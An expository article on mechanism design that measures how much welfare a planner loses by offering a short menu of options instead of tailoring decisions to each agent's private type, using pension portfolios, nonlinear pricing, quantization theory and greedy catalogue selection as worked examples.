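# Menus versus personalised decisions: how much welfare is lost when a planner does not tailor decisions to each agent's type

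## Types, menus and the benchmarks for measuring loss

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to make decisions for people who know something about themselves that the decision-maker does not. For example, a pension fund with thousands of members must decide how much of each member's savings to put into shares, which grow faster on average but can fall sharply, and how much to keep in something safe. Members differ in how much risk they will tolerate, and the fund cannot observe this. It could give everyone the same mix, try to tailor a mix to each member, or offer a short list of mixes and let members choose. How much do members lose, on average, with the short list compared with the tailored mix? The answer also affects how much the fund should be willing to pay to learn each member's risk tolerance.

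Balter and Schweizer (2021), in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, worked this case out in detail, and it serves well for fixing terms. A member's *type* is the private characteristic that determines which decision is best for that member. Here it is risk aversion, written γ; for types in general the letter is θ. The *decision*, m, is the fraction of savings held in shares. In their model the best decision for type γ is

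m = (μ − r) / (σ²γ),

where μ is the expected return on shares, r the safe interest rate and σ the volatility of shares. Suppose shares return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%. Then m = 1/γ: a member of type 1 should hold nothing but shares, and a member of type 10 should hold a tenth in shares. These are *personalised decisions*. A *single decision* is one m for the whole membership. A *menu* is a list of n options, the same for everyone, from which each member picks one.

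Comparing members also requires a common unit. Balter and Schweizer use the certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money that a member would value as highly as the risky investment. Raw utilities have no common scale, so a member who claimed to value money enormously could dominate their sum. For type γ with decision m, the certainty equivalent grows at the annual rate r + (μ − r)m − ½γσ²m². The fund's measure of welfare is the average of this rate over its members.

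More generally, write w(d, θ) for the welfare of an agent of type θ under decision d, and E for the average over the population. Three quantities matter:

- W1 = max over d of E[w(d, θ)], the average welfare from the best single decision.
- Wn, the average welfare from the best menu of n options, when each agent takes the option that is best for that agent.
- W∞ = E[max over d of w(d, θ)], the *full-information benchmark*, in which every agent gets the personalised decision.

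Wn can never be below W1 or above W∞.

### What knowing the types is worth

The *value of personalisation* is the difference between the two ends:

W∞ − W1 = E[max over d of w(d, θ)] − max over d of E[w(d, θ)].

The two terms differ only in whether the planner chooses before or after learning the type. In the example below, half of a fund's members are type 1 and half are type 10, and the fund can hold either 10% or 100% in shares. The entries are percentage points of yearly growth above the safe rate.

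| | 10% in shares | 100% in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (bold) | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| Type 10 (cautious) | 0.20 | −16.00 |
| Average | 0.29 | −7.00 |

The best single decision is 10% in shares, worth 0.29 points a year. With personalised decisions the average is (2.00 + 0.20)/2 = 1.10, so knowing the types is worth 0.81 points a year. A cautious member placed in shares loses 16.2 points, ten times the 1.62 that a bold member loses in the cautious mix. If the fund can hold any mix it likes, the best single decision rises to about 18% in shares, W1 rises to 0.36, and the value of personalisation falls to 0.74. The other 0.07 of the original value arose because the menu lacked a good compromise mix.

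Health economists use the same formula, arranged slightly differently. Heath and Pechlivanoglou (2022), in *Prioritizing Research in an Era of Personalized Medicine*, take the benefit to each patient of the treatment that is best for that patient, subtract the benefit to that patient of the treatment that is best on average, and average the differences. They also point out a serious difficulty in applying the formula, since it requires knowing how the *same* patient would fare under each treatment, which nobody observes. Suppose treatment A gives half the patients a benefit of 10 and the other half 6, while treatment B gives half of them 10 and the other half 4. If the patients who do well on A also do well on B, everyone should get A and personalising is worth nothing. If the patients who do well on A do badly on B, giving each patient the better treatment raises the average benefit from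 8 under A alone to 10. A trial would look identical in the two cases, even if it reported the full spread of results under each treatment. Heath and Pechlivanoglou therefore recommend computing the value of personalising over a range of assumptions about how each patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related.

In *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, Basu and Meltzer (2007) estimate that choosing treatment by each patient's own preferences is worth about $70 million a year for 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States, compared with $0.7 million for finding out which single treatment is cost-effective on average.

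### Why any rule for one agent amounts to a menu

A fund could try to improve on a list with a more elaborate procedure, such as a long questionnaire followed by an interview and a formula that turns the answers into a mix. Two results limit what this can achieve when members give whatever answers suit them best.

The *revelation principle* holds that any outcome such a procedure produces can also be produced by a simpler one, in which the planner asks each agent directly for their type and assigns outcomes to the possible reports so that telling the truth is the agent's best choice. A rule with this property is *incentive compatible*. Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, sketch the standard proof. It removes every answer that no type ever gives, labels the remaining answers by the types that give them, and has the agent name a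 type instead of giving the answer. The agent gains nothing by naming a false type, because doing so could only bring the outcome of an answer that the agent could already have given and chose not to.

Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it over the following years (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007). Although it is not meant to describe real institutions, the principle is useful because finding the best honest-reporting rule is a well-defined mathematical problem, and a researcher who solves it can translate the answer back into something an actual organisation might run.

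The *taxation principle*, due to Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet, supplies that translation. Take any incentive-compatible rule, collect all the outcomes that it assigns to one type or another, and post the collection as a list. Werning, in *Notes on Tax Implementation*, gives the reason in a couple of lines. Let x(θ) be the outcome for type θ and u the agent's own utility. Incentive compatibility means that

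u(x(θ), θ) ≥ u(x(θ′), θ) for all types θ and θ′,

which is the same thing as x(θ) being type θ's favourite in the set of all the x's. The set itself does not depend on θ, so the planner can show everybody the same one. Where the rule involves payments, the price is part of the option. An income tax fits the description: the government cannot see anyone's earning ability, so it posts a schedule of earnings and take-home pay and lets people place themselves on it.

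The questionnaire and the interview therefore achieve no more with a strategic member than a well-chosen list would. They could help only by adding evidence the member does not control, such as a prediction of the member's type from age or income. The equivalence also gives a natural measure of a rule's complexity. Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia (2026), in *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing*, count the distinct outcomes the rule produces across all types, which is the length of the shortest list that produces the same outcomes.

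Both principles need care when there is more than one planner or agent. In an auction each bidder still faces a menu, but its prices depend on what the other bidders report. Dobzinski (2016), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, notes that the menu is fixed only when there is a single agent. A pension fund with many members counts as the single-agent case as long as one member's mix takes nothing away from another's. When several planners deal with the same agent, the simple form of the revelation principle fails because, as Martimort and Stole show, an option that nobody takes may still deter a rival planner from making some offer, so removing it changes the game. The menu approach still works in this case, provided menus may contain such unused options.

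### When a menu does as well as full knowledge

Suppose that members know their own types, that each ranks the mixes exactly as the fund would on that member's behalf, and that the fund can post as many mixes as it likes at no cost. If it posts every mix from 10% to 100% in shares, a member of type γ, for any γ between 1 and 10, picks 1/γ, which is what a fund that knew everyone's type would have assigned. Average welfare is therefore W∞, and the fund does not need to know any member's type or how many members there are of each type.

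Prices can sometimes align the agents' interests with the planner's. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Information*, Bergemann, Shen and colleagues study a seller whose good costs q²/2 to produce in quantity q. A buyer of type θ values q units at θq. If the seller charges q²/2 for q units, the buyer's private gain, θq − q²/2, equals the total gain to society, so each buyer chooses the efficient quantity, q = θ.

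Information about individual types is therefore valuable only when there are few options, the planner must pick those few without knowing how types are distributed, the planner and agents want different things, the planner has to rely on predictions of type, agents choose badly, or capacity is so scarce that one person's choice makes another worse off.

Information about types can also be worthless when options are limited. Balter and Schweizer compare a planner who sorts members into n groups and imposes a mix on each group with one who offers n mixes and lets members choose. The two give the same result at the optimum because, for any list of mixes, the best assignment gives each member the one they would have picked anyway. So if the fund can only run n portfolios, because each one needs a regulator's approval, knowing every member's type adds nothing to Wn. But if the fund could run any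 number of portfolios and the limit is that members cannot sensibly read through hundreds of them, knowing the types is worth the full W∞ − Wn, because the fund could tailor a mix to each member without offering a list.

Lahr and colleagues call both kinds of obstacle complexity costs, and expect them to fall as information technology improves and AI tools help buyers search long lists. Amazon's cloud computing service offered one type of rented machine in 2006 and now lists more than 1,300 in a single region. That is about as close to "unlimited options" as a real menu gets, but a profit-seeking seller designed it, so its length is not evidence that buyers are near W∞.

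How far interests coincide can matter as much as the number of options. In Basu and Meltzer's prostate cancer example, the $70 million almost disappears when insurance leaves the treatments' relative costs out of the decision. Fitting the treatment to the patient's preferences then adds little to welfare after the cost of treatment is counted.

### Three ways to state a loss

Writers on menus report results in three measures, and the percentages are not interchangeable. The *absolute loss* is W∞ − Wn. The *ratio of welfare levels* is Wn/W∞. The *share of the gain*, (Wn − W1)/(W∞ − W1), is the part of the value of personalisation that the menu achieves.

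When the seller's costs are q²/2 and types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bergemann and colleagues find that W∞ = 1/6 and Wn = 1/6 − 1/(24n²). The best single quantity is ½, and the best pair is ¼ and ¾.

| Options | Wn | Absolute loss | Ratio of levels | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 94% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.164 | 0.003 | 98% | 94% |

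A single decision scores 75% on the ratio without any personalisation, whereas a two-option menu's 75% on the share of the gain means that the menu achieves three quarters of the gain possible from personalisation.

The ratio is the most likely of the three to mislead, because it depends on where one puts zero. Balter and Schweizer calculate their ratios from only the part of the growth rate that depends on preferences, leaving out the safe return that every member gets regardless. For types between 1 and 10, they show that personalised decisions yield at most 3.025 times as much as the best single decision. The fund with half its members at each extreme attains that bound. Personalised decisions yield 1.10 points there and the single decision yields 0.36, so the single decision keeps 33%. If a safe return of 2% is counted as part of welfare, the figures become 3.10 and 2.36, and the single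 decision keeps 76%, even though the members and their portfolios are the same.

Adding a constant to everyone's welfare changes neither the absolute loss nor the share of the gain. The absolute loss is the right measure to compare with a cost, such as that of running another portfolio or surveying the members. The share of the gain has no units, so it allows comparisons between a pension fund and a hospital, but it doesn't show whether the gain was worth having, since a menu can secure 90% of a negligible gain.

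"Optimal" can mean the best a planner could do with full information or the best any menu can do under private information. These benchmarks coincide when agents want what the planner wants, but they differ if the same seller maximises profit instead of welfare. A seller who could see each buyer's type would supply q = θ, charge the buyer's entire valuation, and earn 1/6 on average. A seller who cannot see types earns at most 1/12, however long the menu, partly because buyers who value the good highly must keep some of the surplus (an *information rent*) or they would pretend to prefer a cheaper option. With the best menu of two quantities, plus the choice of buying nothing, the seller earns 0.08, which is 96% of the profit from an unlimited menu and 48% of the profit from knowing every buyer's type. Bergemann and colleagues measure the seller's loss from short menus against the 1/12, which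 is the right comparison for deciding how many options to offer, while the 1/6 is the right one for deciding what to pay for information about the buyers.

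## How the loss shrinks as options are added

Suppose the planner and the agents want the same thing, agents know their own types, and the planner knows how types are distributed. The only obstacle is that the menu can hold at most n options. The welfare loss depends on how far agents end up from their ideal decisions and on how much that distance hurts them. The simplest case is the one from the previous section, in which a quantity q costs q²/2 to produce and an agent of type θ values it at θq.

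### Welfare loss as squared error

The surplus from giving q to type θ can be rewritten by completing the square:

θq − q²/2 = θ²/2 − (θ − q)²/2.

The first term is the surplus from the ideal quantity, q = θ, and the second is the loss from missing it. Averaging over agents gives

W∞ = ½E[θ²] and W∞ − Wn = ½E[(θ − q(θ))²],

where q(θ) is the option that type θ ends up with. Choosing the best menu therefore means choosing n numbers that approximate the agents' types with the smallest mean squared error.

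As Bergemann and colleagues point out, engineers had already studied this problem under the name quantization. A digital telephone line can carry only a limited number of voltage levels, so each sample of a voice signal has to be rounded to one of them, and the engineer wants the levels that produce the least noise. *Least Squares Quantization in PCM* (Lloyd, 1982), which had circulated at Bell Laboratories since 1957, gives the conditions that the best levels must satisfy.

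With one option, the best quantity is the mean type and the mean squared error is the variance. The value of personalisation is therefore half the variance of types, and the share of the gain is

1 − (mean squared error with n options) / Var(θ).

In this model a planner who wants to know what personalised decisions are worth only has to estimate how widely types vary.

### What the best menu looks like

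A menu settles which quantities to offer and which agents end up with each. Either choice is easy once the other is fixed.

Start with the groups. If everyone in group A gets the same q, the average of (θ − q)² over the group has slope 2(q − E[θ | A]) in q, which is zero at q = E[θ | A]. So each option must equal the mean type of its group. Now fix the options instead, in increasing order q₁, …, qₙ. Each type loses least with the nearest option, so the groups are intervals, and the boundary between neighbouring groups lies halfway between their options:

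θₖ = ½(qₖ + qₖ₊₁).

These are the Lloyd-Max conditions, and the best menu has to satisfy both.

The first condition also holds in a more general model, with surplus θv(q) − c(q) for some value function v and cost function c. A group's average surplus depends on its types only through their mean, so the group should get the ideal quantity for its mean type. The boundary is now the type for whom the next option's extra value equals its extra cost, which need not be halfway. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) analyses finite menus in this setting for a profit-maximising seller, and the same method works for a welfare-maximising planner.

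The planner can get agents into the right groups without seeing their types by charging each option's production cost, qₖ²/2. As before, each agent's private gain then equals total surplus, so each agent picks the option nearest their type. When types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best two options are ¼ and ¾, priced at 1/32 and 9/32. The larger option gives an agent of type θ an extra half unit, worth θ/2, for an extra ¼ in price, so types above ½ choose ¾ and types below ½ choose ¼.

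Types below 1/8 would rather buy nothing than pay 1/32 for the smaller quantity. If agents may decline, buying nothing is a free extra option, and welfare is a little higher than Wn. If everyone must take something, as members of a pension fund must, the planner can lower both prices by 1/32. Nobody is then worse off than with nothing, and everyone's preference between the two options stays the same.

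### Computing a menu from data

The planner can use the two conditions to find a menu from a sample of types, such as survey estimates of demand. The planner guesses the boundaries, sets each option to the mean of its group, moves the boundaries to the midpoints between the options, and repeats until nothing changes. With two options and evenly spread types, a first guess of 0.2 for the boundary gives group means of 0.1 and 0.6, whose midpoint is 0.35. The next two rounds move the boundary to 0.425 and 0.4625, and each round halves the remaining distance to ½. No round can increase the loss, because each step picks either the best options for the current groups or the best groups for the current options.

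The procedure can still stop at a bad menu. Suppose types form two clusters of equal size and width, far apart, and the planner has four options. The best menu has two options for each cluster, but a menu with three for one and one for the other also satisfies both conditions and loses more than twice as much welfare. If the procedure reaches this menu, it stays there, because moving an option across the gap would raise the loss before lowering it.

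Lloyd also reports an example, due to J. L. Kelly, in which the types form no separate clusters. In one version, rescaled so that types lie between 0 and 1, a tenth of the agents are spread evenly over the lower half of the range and the rest evenly over the upper half. The options ¼ and ¾ satisfy both conditions, with a loss of 1/96, but so do ½ and 5/6, with a loss of 1/120. An algorithm that starts with the boundary anywhere below ½ ends up at the first menu, which loses 25% more than the second. The first menu is not even a local optimum, since moving the boundary slightly upwards would set the algorithm moving again.

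Trying several starting points helps, and an exact method exists when types differ along a single line. Since the groups are intervals, the best division of the first 50 agents in a sorted list into three groups consists of some last group plus the best division of everyone before it into two. A computer can therefore build the whole solution from smaller ones. *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* (Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) compares several such methods, including ones for other measures of loss. It notes that the problem is NP-hard even in two dimensions, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

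### How fast the loss falls

When types spread evenly between 0 and 1, symmetry suggests n equal intervals with an option in the middle of each, and this menu is indeed the best one. The boundaries are k/n and the options are (k − ½)/n. (The example printed by Bergemann and colleagues has (k − 1)/2 in place of k − ½, which must be a misprint, since it would put the only option of a one-item menu at zero.) The variance within an interval of width 1/n is 1/(12n²), and the loss is half of that:

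W∞ − Wn = 1/(24n²).

The figures given earlier for one, two and four options follow from this formula, which makes the share of the gain 1 − 1/n².

Evenly spread types are a favourable case. Lloyd's calculations for the normal distribution (the bell curve) provide a comparison, and the share of the gain there doesn't depend on the curve's mean or spread.

| Options | Share of the gain, evenly spread types | Share of the gain, normal distribution |
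|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.1% |

When agents' types follow a bell curve, a few agents are far out in the tails, and a short menu must either serve them poorly or devote options to them. The best four-option menu has options at 0.45 and 1.51 standard deviations on each side of the mean. Each inner option serves about 34% of the agents and each outer one about 16%.

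For long menus, Lloyd gives a general rule that the engineers Panter and Dite had found earlier. The density of options at any point should be proportional to the cube root of the density of types there, so a region with eight times as many agents gets only twice as many options. The share of the gain that the menu misses then approaches a constant divided by n². The constant is 1 for evenly spread types, about 2.7 for the normal distribution and 4.5 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. The best menu length therefore depends a good deal on the shape of the distribution, but doubling an already long menu cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter in all three cases.

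### A bound for any distribution

Even without knowing how types are distributed, the planner can be sure that the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of types between 0 and 1, the best menu of n options loses at most 1/(8n²).

1. Cut the range into n equal intervals and offer the mean type of each. This menu may not be the best one, so its loss is at least as large as that of the best menu.
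2. Within an interval, the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It can't exceed the average squared distance from the midpoint, since the mean is the point that makes this average smallest. Nobody is further than 1/(2n) from the midpoint, so the variance is at most 1/(4n²).
3. The loss is half the average of these variances, and so at most 1/(8n²).

The second step shows that a planner who knows only the range of the distribution can get the same guarantee by offering the midpoints. If the range has length L, the bound becomes L²/(8n²).

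No rate faster than 1/n² holds for every distribution, because the loss is 1/(24n²) when types are evenly spread. The loss can be much smaller for particular populations. For example, n options eliminate it if there are only n distinct types.

The bound limits the absolute loss, but it can be a poor guide to the share of the gain from personalisation that a menu secures. Suppose 98% of agents are of type ½, 1% are of type 0 and 1% are of type 1. Personalisation is then worth 0.0025 in total, so the two-option bound of 0.031 is too large to be useful. The best two-option menu secures only about half of the gain, because it leaves one of the extreme types with an option meant for the middle.

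### Where the rate comes from

The 1/n² result came from research on electricity rationing. When power runs short, a utility can cut customers off at random, or it can sell places in a queue beforehand, so that customers who paid for high priority keep their supply longest. Chao and Wilson (1987), in *Priority Service*, found that several priority classes capture most of the efficiency gains. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, then proved that the loss from having only n classes falls as 1/n². He divided customers into equal classes to obtain the limit, but did not use quantization theory.

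*Coarse Matching* (McAfee, 2002) illustrates the mechanism with an example. A customer who values power at x and receives it with probability y gets xy on average, and both x and y range evenly from 0 to 1. Giving the best service to the customers who value it most yields 1/3 on average, and random service yields 1/4. With n equal classes the average is 1/3 − 1/(12n²), so the classes again capture 1 − 1/n² of the gain over random service. The rest is lost because everyone in a class has the same chance of service, although those with higher values should have a slightly better one. Within a class, customers' values differ by at most 1/n, and so do the service probabilities they should have had. The loss is on the order of the product of these two differences, or 1/n².

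Hoppe, Moldovanu and Ozdenoren (2008), in *Coarse Matching with Incomplete Information*, call Wilson's result elegant but not very informative about small numbers of classes. The criticism is fair. The result gives the rate at which the loss falls but not its initial size, so guarantees for menus of two need separate arguments.

In the single-agent model the two small factors are the distance to the nearest option and the harm per unit of distance, which itself shrinks as the distance does. This happens whenever welfare is a smooth function of the decision with its peak at the ideal. Welfare is flat at the peak, so a small move away costs almost nothing. In symbols, if d* is the ideal decision for type θ and κ measures how sharply welfare curves there, then

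w(d*, θ) − w(d, θ) ≈ ½κ(d − d*)².

In the pension fund, where shares have a volatility of 20%, a member of type 4 should hold 25% in shares. Holding 30% instead costs that member 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. Holding 50% is an error five times as large, and it costs 25 times as much, or 0.5 percentage points a year.

The loss shrinks more slowly when welfare has a kink at the ideal instead of a smooth peak. Suppose travellers' preferred departure times are spread evenly over a day with n buses, and each minute away from the preferred time is equally bad. The average gap to the nearest bus is 1/(4n) of a day, so doubling the number of buses only halves the loss, and n buses achieve a share 1 − 1/n of the gain from full personalisation. Four buses achieve 75% of the gain, compared with 94% under squared losses. The best option for a group is also now its median type, which minimises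 the average distance, instead of the mean, which is best under squared losses.

The loss may also fail to shrink at this rate when decisions come only in whole units. If a patient can have surgery or drugs and nothing in between, the two options are not close to each other, and leaving one off the menu may make some patients much worse off, however smooth their preferences are. Once both are on offer, the loss is zero. A result on profits in a market with buyers and sellers suggests how large the loss from such cuts can be. *Two-Sided Screening in Quality-Differentiated Markets* (2026) shows that if the best unrestricted menu has n qualities, cutting it to m is guaranteed to preserve only a fraction m/n of the profit, and in some markets no more than that can be preserved.

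Indivisibility does not always cause this much loss. Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal (2007), in *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication*, consider an auction of a single item in which each bidder can send only one of k messages. The item can go to the wrong bidder only if the highest bidders send the same message, which happens with a probability of order 1/k. Their valuations are then close, so the average loss from a misallocation is also of order 1/k. The product of the two is an expected loss of order 1/k² again. With the buses, nearly every traveller suffers some loss, and only the size of that loss shrinks as options are added.

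The loss shrinks more slowly when agents differ in more traits. *Nonlinear Pricing with Finite Information* (Bergemann, Yeh and Zhang, 2021) finds that with d traits and n options, the loss falls as 1/n^(2/d).

### How many options are worth offering

If options were free the planner would keep adding them. Hoppe and colleagues list several reasons why they are not free, including the cost of producing different qualities, the planner's need for more detailed information, and the effort agents spend on working out which option suits them. Let each option cost c per agent. With evenly spread types, the planner wants to minimise

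1/(24n²) + cn.

Setting the derivative to zero gives −1/(12n³) + c = 0, so the best length is about

n = (1/(12c))^(1/3).

Since n must be a whole number, the exact rule is to keep adding options as long as the next one saves more than c. As a percentage of W∞, the second option saves 18.8%, the third 3.5%, the fourth 1.2% and the fifth 0.6%. If an option costs 1% of W∞, the planner should offer four. If it costs 0.1%, the planner should offer eight.

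Because of the cube root, an error by a factor of eight in estimating c changes the recommended menu length only by a factor of two. For the same reason, large populations do not need very long menus. If each option has a fixed setup cost, the cost per agent falls in proportion to the population, so a fund with eight times as many members should offer about twice as many mixes. At the optimum, the planner spends twice as much on the options as the agents still lose from imperfect fit.

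If the main burden is asking agents questions, the loss should be measured against the number of questions instead of the number of options. An agent who answers b yes-or-no questions can choose among 2ᵇ options, so each further question cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous level. With evenly spread types, three questions secure 98.4% of the gain from full personalisation.

Wong (2014) proves in *The Choice of the Number of Varieties* that, for a seller who maximises profit, each further option adds less than the one before and the gain from one more is at most of order 1/n³. The derivative above has the same order.

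*The Limited Gains From Complex Tariffs* (Miravete, 2007) applied the stopping rule to mobile telephone companies in the United States between 1984 and 1988, when many had a temporary local monopoly. Each calling plan combined a monthly fee with a price per minute, and more than half of the observed price lists contained just one plan worth taking. A company that stopped at n plans must have found the nth worth its cost but not the next, which puts limits on the cost of marketing a plan. Companies with one plan gave up an estimated 35 cents of monthly profit per potential customer by not adding a second, while those with three gave up an estimated 7 cents by stopping there. One plan earned about 97% of the profit from an unlimited list, and two earned over 99%.

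These percentages are much higher than the ones for fixed quantities, partly because customers on the same calling plan still choose how many minutes to use, so each plan already allows some tailoring. The percentages also measure profit instead of welfare. Miravete's method infers what a plan cost by assuming that companies chose the number of plans optimally, so the figures can't be used to judge whether the companies offered the right number.

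## Types that differ in several ways, and options from a fixed list

Pension fund members may differ in several traits, such as their tolerance of risk, how soon they will retire, and whether they mind owning shares in oil companies. A menu then has to cover combinations of these traits, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of traits.

### Each added trait multiplies the options

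Suppose agents differ in d traits, each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. A decision sets one quantity for each trait, at the same cost as before. The welfare loss is still half the squared error, now summed over the d traits. A planner who offers k levels for every trait has a menu of n = kᵈ options, and each trait adds 1/(24k²) to the loss. Since k = n^(1/d), the total loss is

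d / (24n^(2/d)).

A single option loses d/24, so this menu loses a fraction n^(−2/d) of the value of personalisation. Bergemann and colleagues report the same rate, which becomes 1/n² when there is one trait.

| Traits | Options that cut the loss to a quarter | Options that cut the loss to a hundredth | Share of the loss that remains when a long menu doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 25% |
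| 2 | 4 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | 76% |

This happens because a menu of n options divides the space of types into n regions, each with about 1/n of the volume. With d traits, the width of a region is roughly the d-th root of its volume. With five traits, a region that holds one agent in 100,000 still spans a tenth of the range of every trait. Its members are as far from their ideal on each trait as they would be with one trait and ten options.

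No arrangement can improve the rate. Of all regions with a given volume, a ball has the smallest average squared distance from its centre, and its radius also shrinks only as the d-th root of its volume. Zador's theorem, a central result in quantization, extends the rate to uneven distributions. If types have a density without very heavy tails, the loss multiplied by n^(2/d) converges to a constant as the menu grows.

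Boutoille and Pagès (2026), in *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*, extend the theorem to losses that measure the gap between a smooth convex function and its tangent. Planners face such losses when agents' valuations are linear in their types but costs are not quadratic. The surplus from the personalised decision is then a convex function of type, and giving an agent the option meant for another type loses the gap between this function and its tangent at the other type. So the shape of a smooth cost function affects the constant but not the rate.

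### What joint design gains

Offering k levels of every trait arranges the options in a square grid. A planner who designs whole combinations can do a little better. With two traits, the best long menu arranges the options in a honeycomb, which cuts the loss by 3.8% because a hexagon is closer to a circle than a square is. With three traits, the best arrangement known cuts the loss by 5.7%. *Optimality of the D₄ lattice quantizer* (Liu, 2026) proves which regular arrangement is best for four traits. Its loss is 13/(10√2), or about 92%, of the grid's, and the grid would need about 18% more options to match it. Comparison with a ball shows that the reduction can't exceed 12% for five traits, or about 30% for any number of traits.

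These figures are for independent, evenly spread traits. Bergemann, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-dimensional mechanism design with limited information*, describe the reduction from well-chosen bundles as significant and attribute it to correlation among the traits. The gains can be very large when traits are correlated, but "significant" seems generous for the case here.

Suppose two traits always take the same value, so all types lie on the diagonal of the square. A grid of 10 by 10 has 100 options, but agents only pick the ten on the diagonal. Moving the other 90 onto the diagonal cuts the loss to a hundredth of what it was. Because the types effectively have one dimension, the loss with n options falls as 1/n².

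Real traits are rarely tied so closely. Suppose instead that types fill a strip one unit long and a tenth of a unit wide. Ten options in a row along the strip cut the loss to 2% of its single-option level, whereas two independent traits with equal ranges would need about 50 options to do the same. Dividing the strip's width as well becomes worthwhile only at about 20 options. Beyond that, the loss falls at the slower two-trait rate, but from a much lower level. The effective number of dimensions therefore depends on how many options the planner can offer, and the options on a short menu should be spread along the direction in which types vary most.

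### Choosing from a catalogue

So far the planner could place options anywhere. In practice the options often come from a fixed list, as when a hospital decides which of the existing drugs to stock. If uᵢⱼ is the value of item j to person i, the planner looks for the set S of k items that maximises

F(S) = Σᵢ max over j in S of uᵢⱼ.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (1998) studied a general version of this task in *Segmentation Problems*. They argued that a pattern in customer data is valuable to a company only as far as it improves a decision. In one of their examples, a company prints catalogues with room for r products each. If it prints one catalogue, it should include the r most popular products. If it prints two and sends each customer whichever suits them better, finding the best pair is NP-hard.

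Electing a committee by the Chamberlin-Courant voting rule is a catalogue problem with candidates as the items. Each voter ranks all the candidates and is represented by the elected candidate they rank highest. The rule elects the k candidates that give voters the best-ranked representatives on average.

Choosing a menu of single items is also NP-hard. If each person either likes an item or doesn't, deciding whether k items can be chosen so that every person likes at least one of them is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. A computer can check every menu if the catalogue is short, since there are only 15,504 ways to choose 5 items from 20, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100.

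The problem becomes much easier when people differ in only one dimension. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2014), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, give a fast exact algorithm for the Chamberlin-Courant rule when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be ordered along a line so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise find that most of their segmentation problems have fast solutions when the number of dimensions is small and fixed.

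### Greedy selection and its guarantee

A simple method for the general case is to start with the best single item and keep adding whichever item raises F the most. If utilities are never negative, this greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best menu. The proof uses the fact that F has diminishing returns. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published the underlying theorem in 1978, and *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) credits Lu and Boutilier with the guarantee for the Chamberlin-Courant rule.

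1. If a person's best option so far is worth a, a new item worth u adds u − a when u is larger than a, and nothing otherwise. This gain can only shrink as the menu grows, because a can only rise. The same is therefore true of the total gain over all people.
2. Let F* be the value of the best menu of k items, and suppose greedy's current menu is worth F. Adding all k items of the best menu to greedy's menu would raise its value to at least F*. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them alone sum to at least F* − F, so at least one item gains (F* − F)/k or more.
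3. Greedy picks the item with the largest gain, so each pick leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏF*, which is less than F*/e.

The 63% is a ratio of welfare levels, but the same argument also bounds the gain over a single decision. Greedy's first pick is the best single item, and each of the other k − 1 picks closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best menu of k items. The greedy menu therefore achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^(k−1) of the best menu's gain over the best single item. This share is 50% for two items and 56% for three, and it approaches 63% for long menus. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same formula for problems in which some utilities are negative.

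For example, suppose a hospital has four equally large groups of patients and there are four drugs. Each entry is the benefit of one drug to one group, and every patient gets the drug in stock that most benefits their group.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Drug D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Group 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Group 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
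| Total | 24 | 20 | 20 | 23 |

The greedy method starts with A, which has the highest total. Adding B then gains 4 for group 1 and 3 for group 2, or 7 in all, compared with 6 for C and 5 for D. The greedy method therefore picks A and B, with a total of 31, while the best pair, B and C, has a total of 37. Compared with stocking A alone, the greedy pair gains 7 points and the best pair gains 13. The greedy method thus achieves 54% of the possible gain, which is close to the worst case of 50%.

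Greedy misses the best pair because it starts with A, a compromise drug that is the best single choice but becomes unnecessary once the specialised drugs are in stock. If the hospital can stock a third drug, greedy adds C and reaches 37. No patient then takes A, and replacing it with D would raise the total to 38, the full-information benchmark. A planner can correct such mistakes by checking, after greedy finishes, whether swapping one item for another would help. In the two-drug case, replacing A with C gives the best pair.

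The guarantee also weakens if each option has a cost and the planner wants to maximise welfare minus costs. Kleinberg and colleagues show that no fixed percentage holds in every such case, and that their guarantee depends on the ratio of the best menu's net gain to its cost.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the planner counts only ranks, as the Chamberlin-Courant rule does. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, use a random menu as their benchmark. If k items are drawn at random from m, each person's favourite among them has an average rank of (m + 1)/(k + 1). With 100 items and a menu of nine, people on average get about their tenth choice. Greedy's average rank is never worse than twice the benchmark, and another fast algorithm always matches it. In the worst case, no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better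 rank, even when a far better menu exists, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. Ranks don't measure how strongly people feel, so a tenth choice may be nearly as good as the first or nearly worthless.

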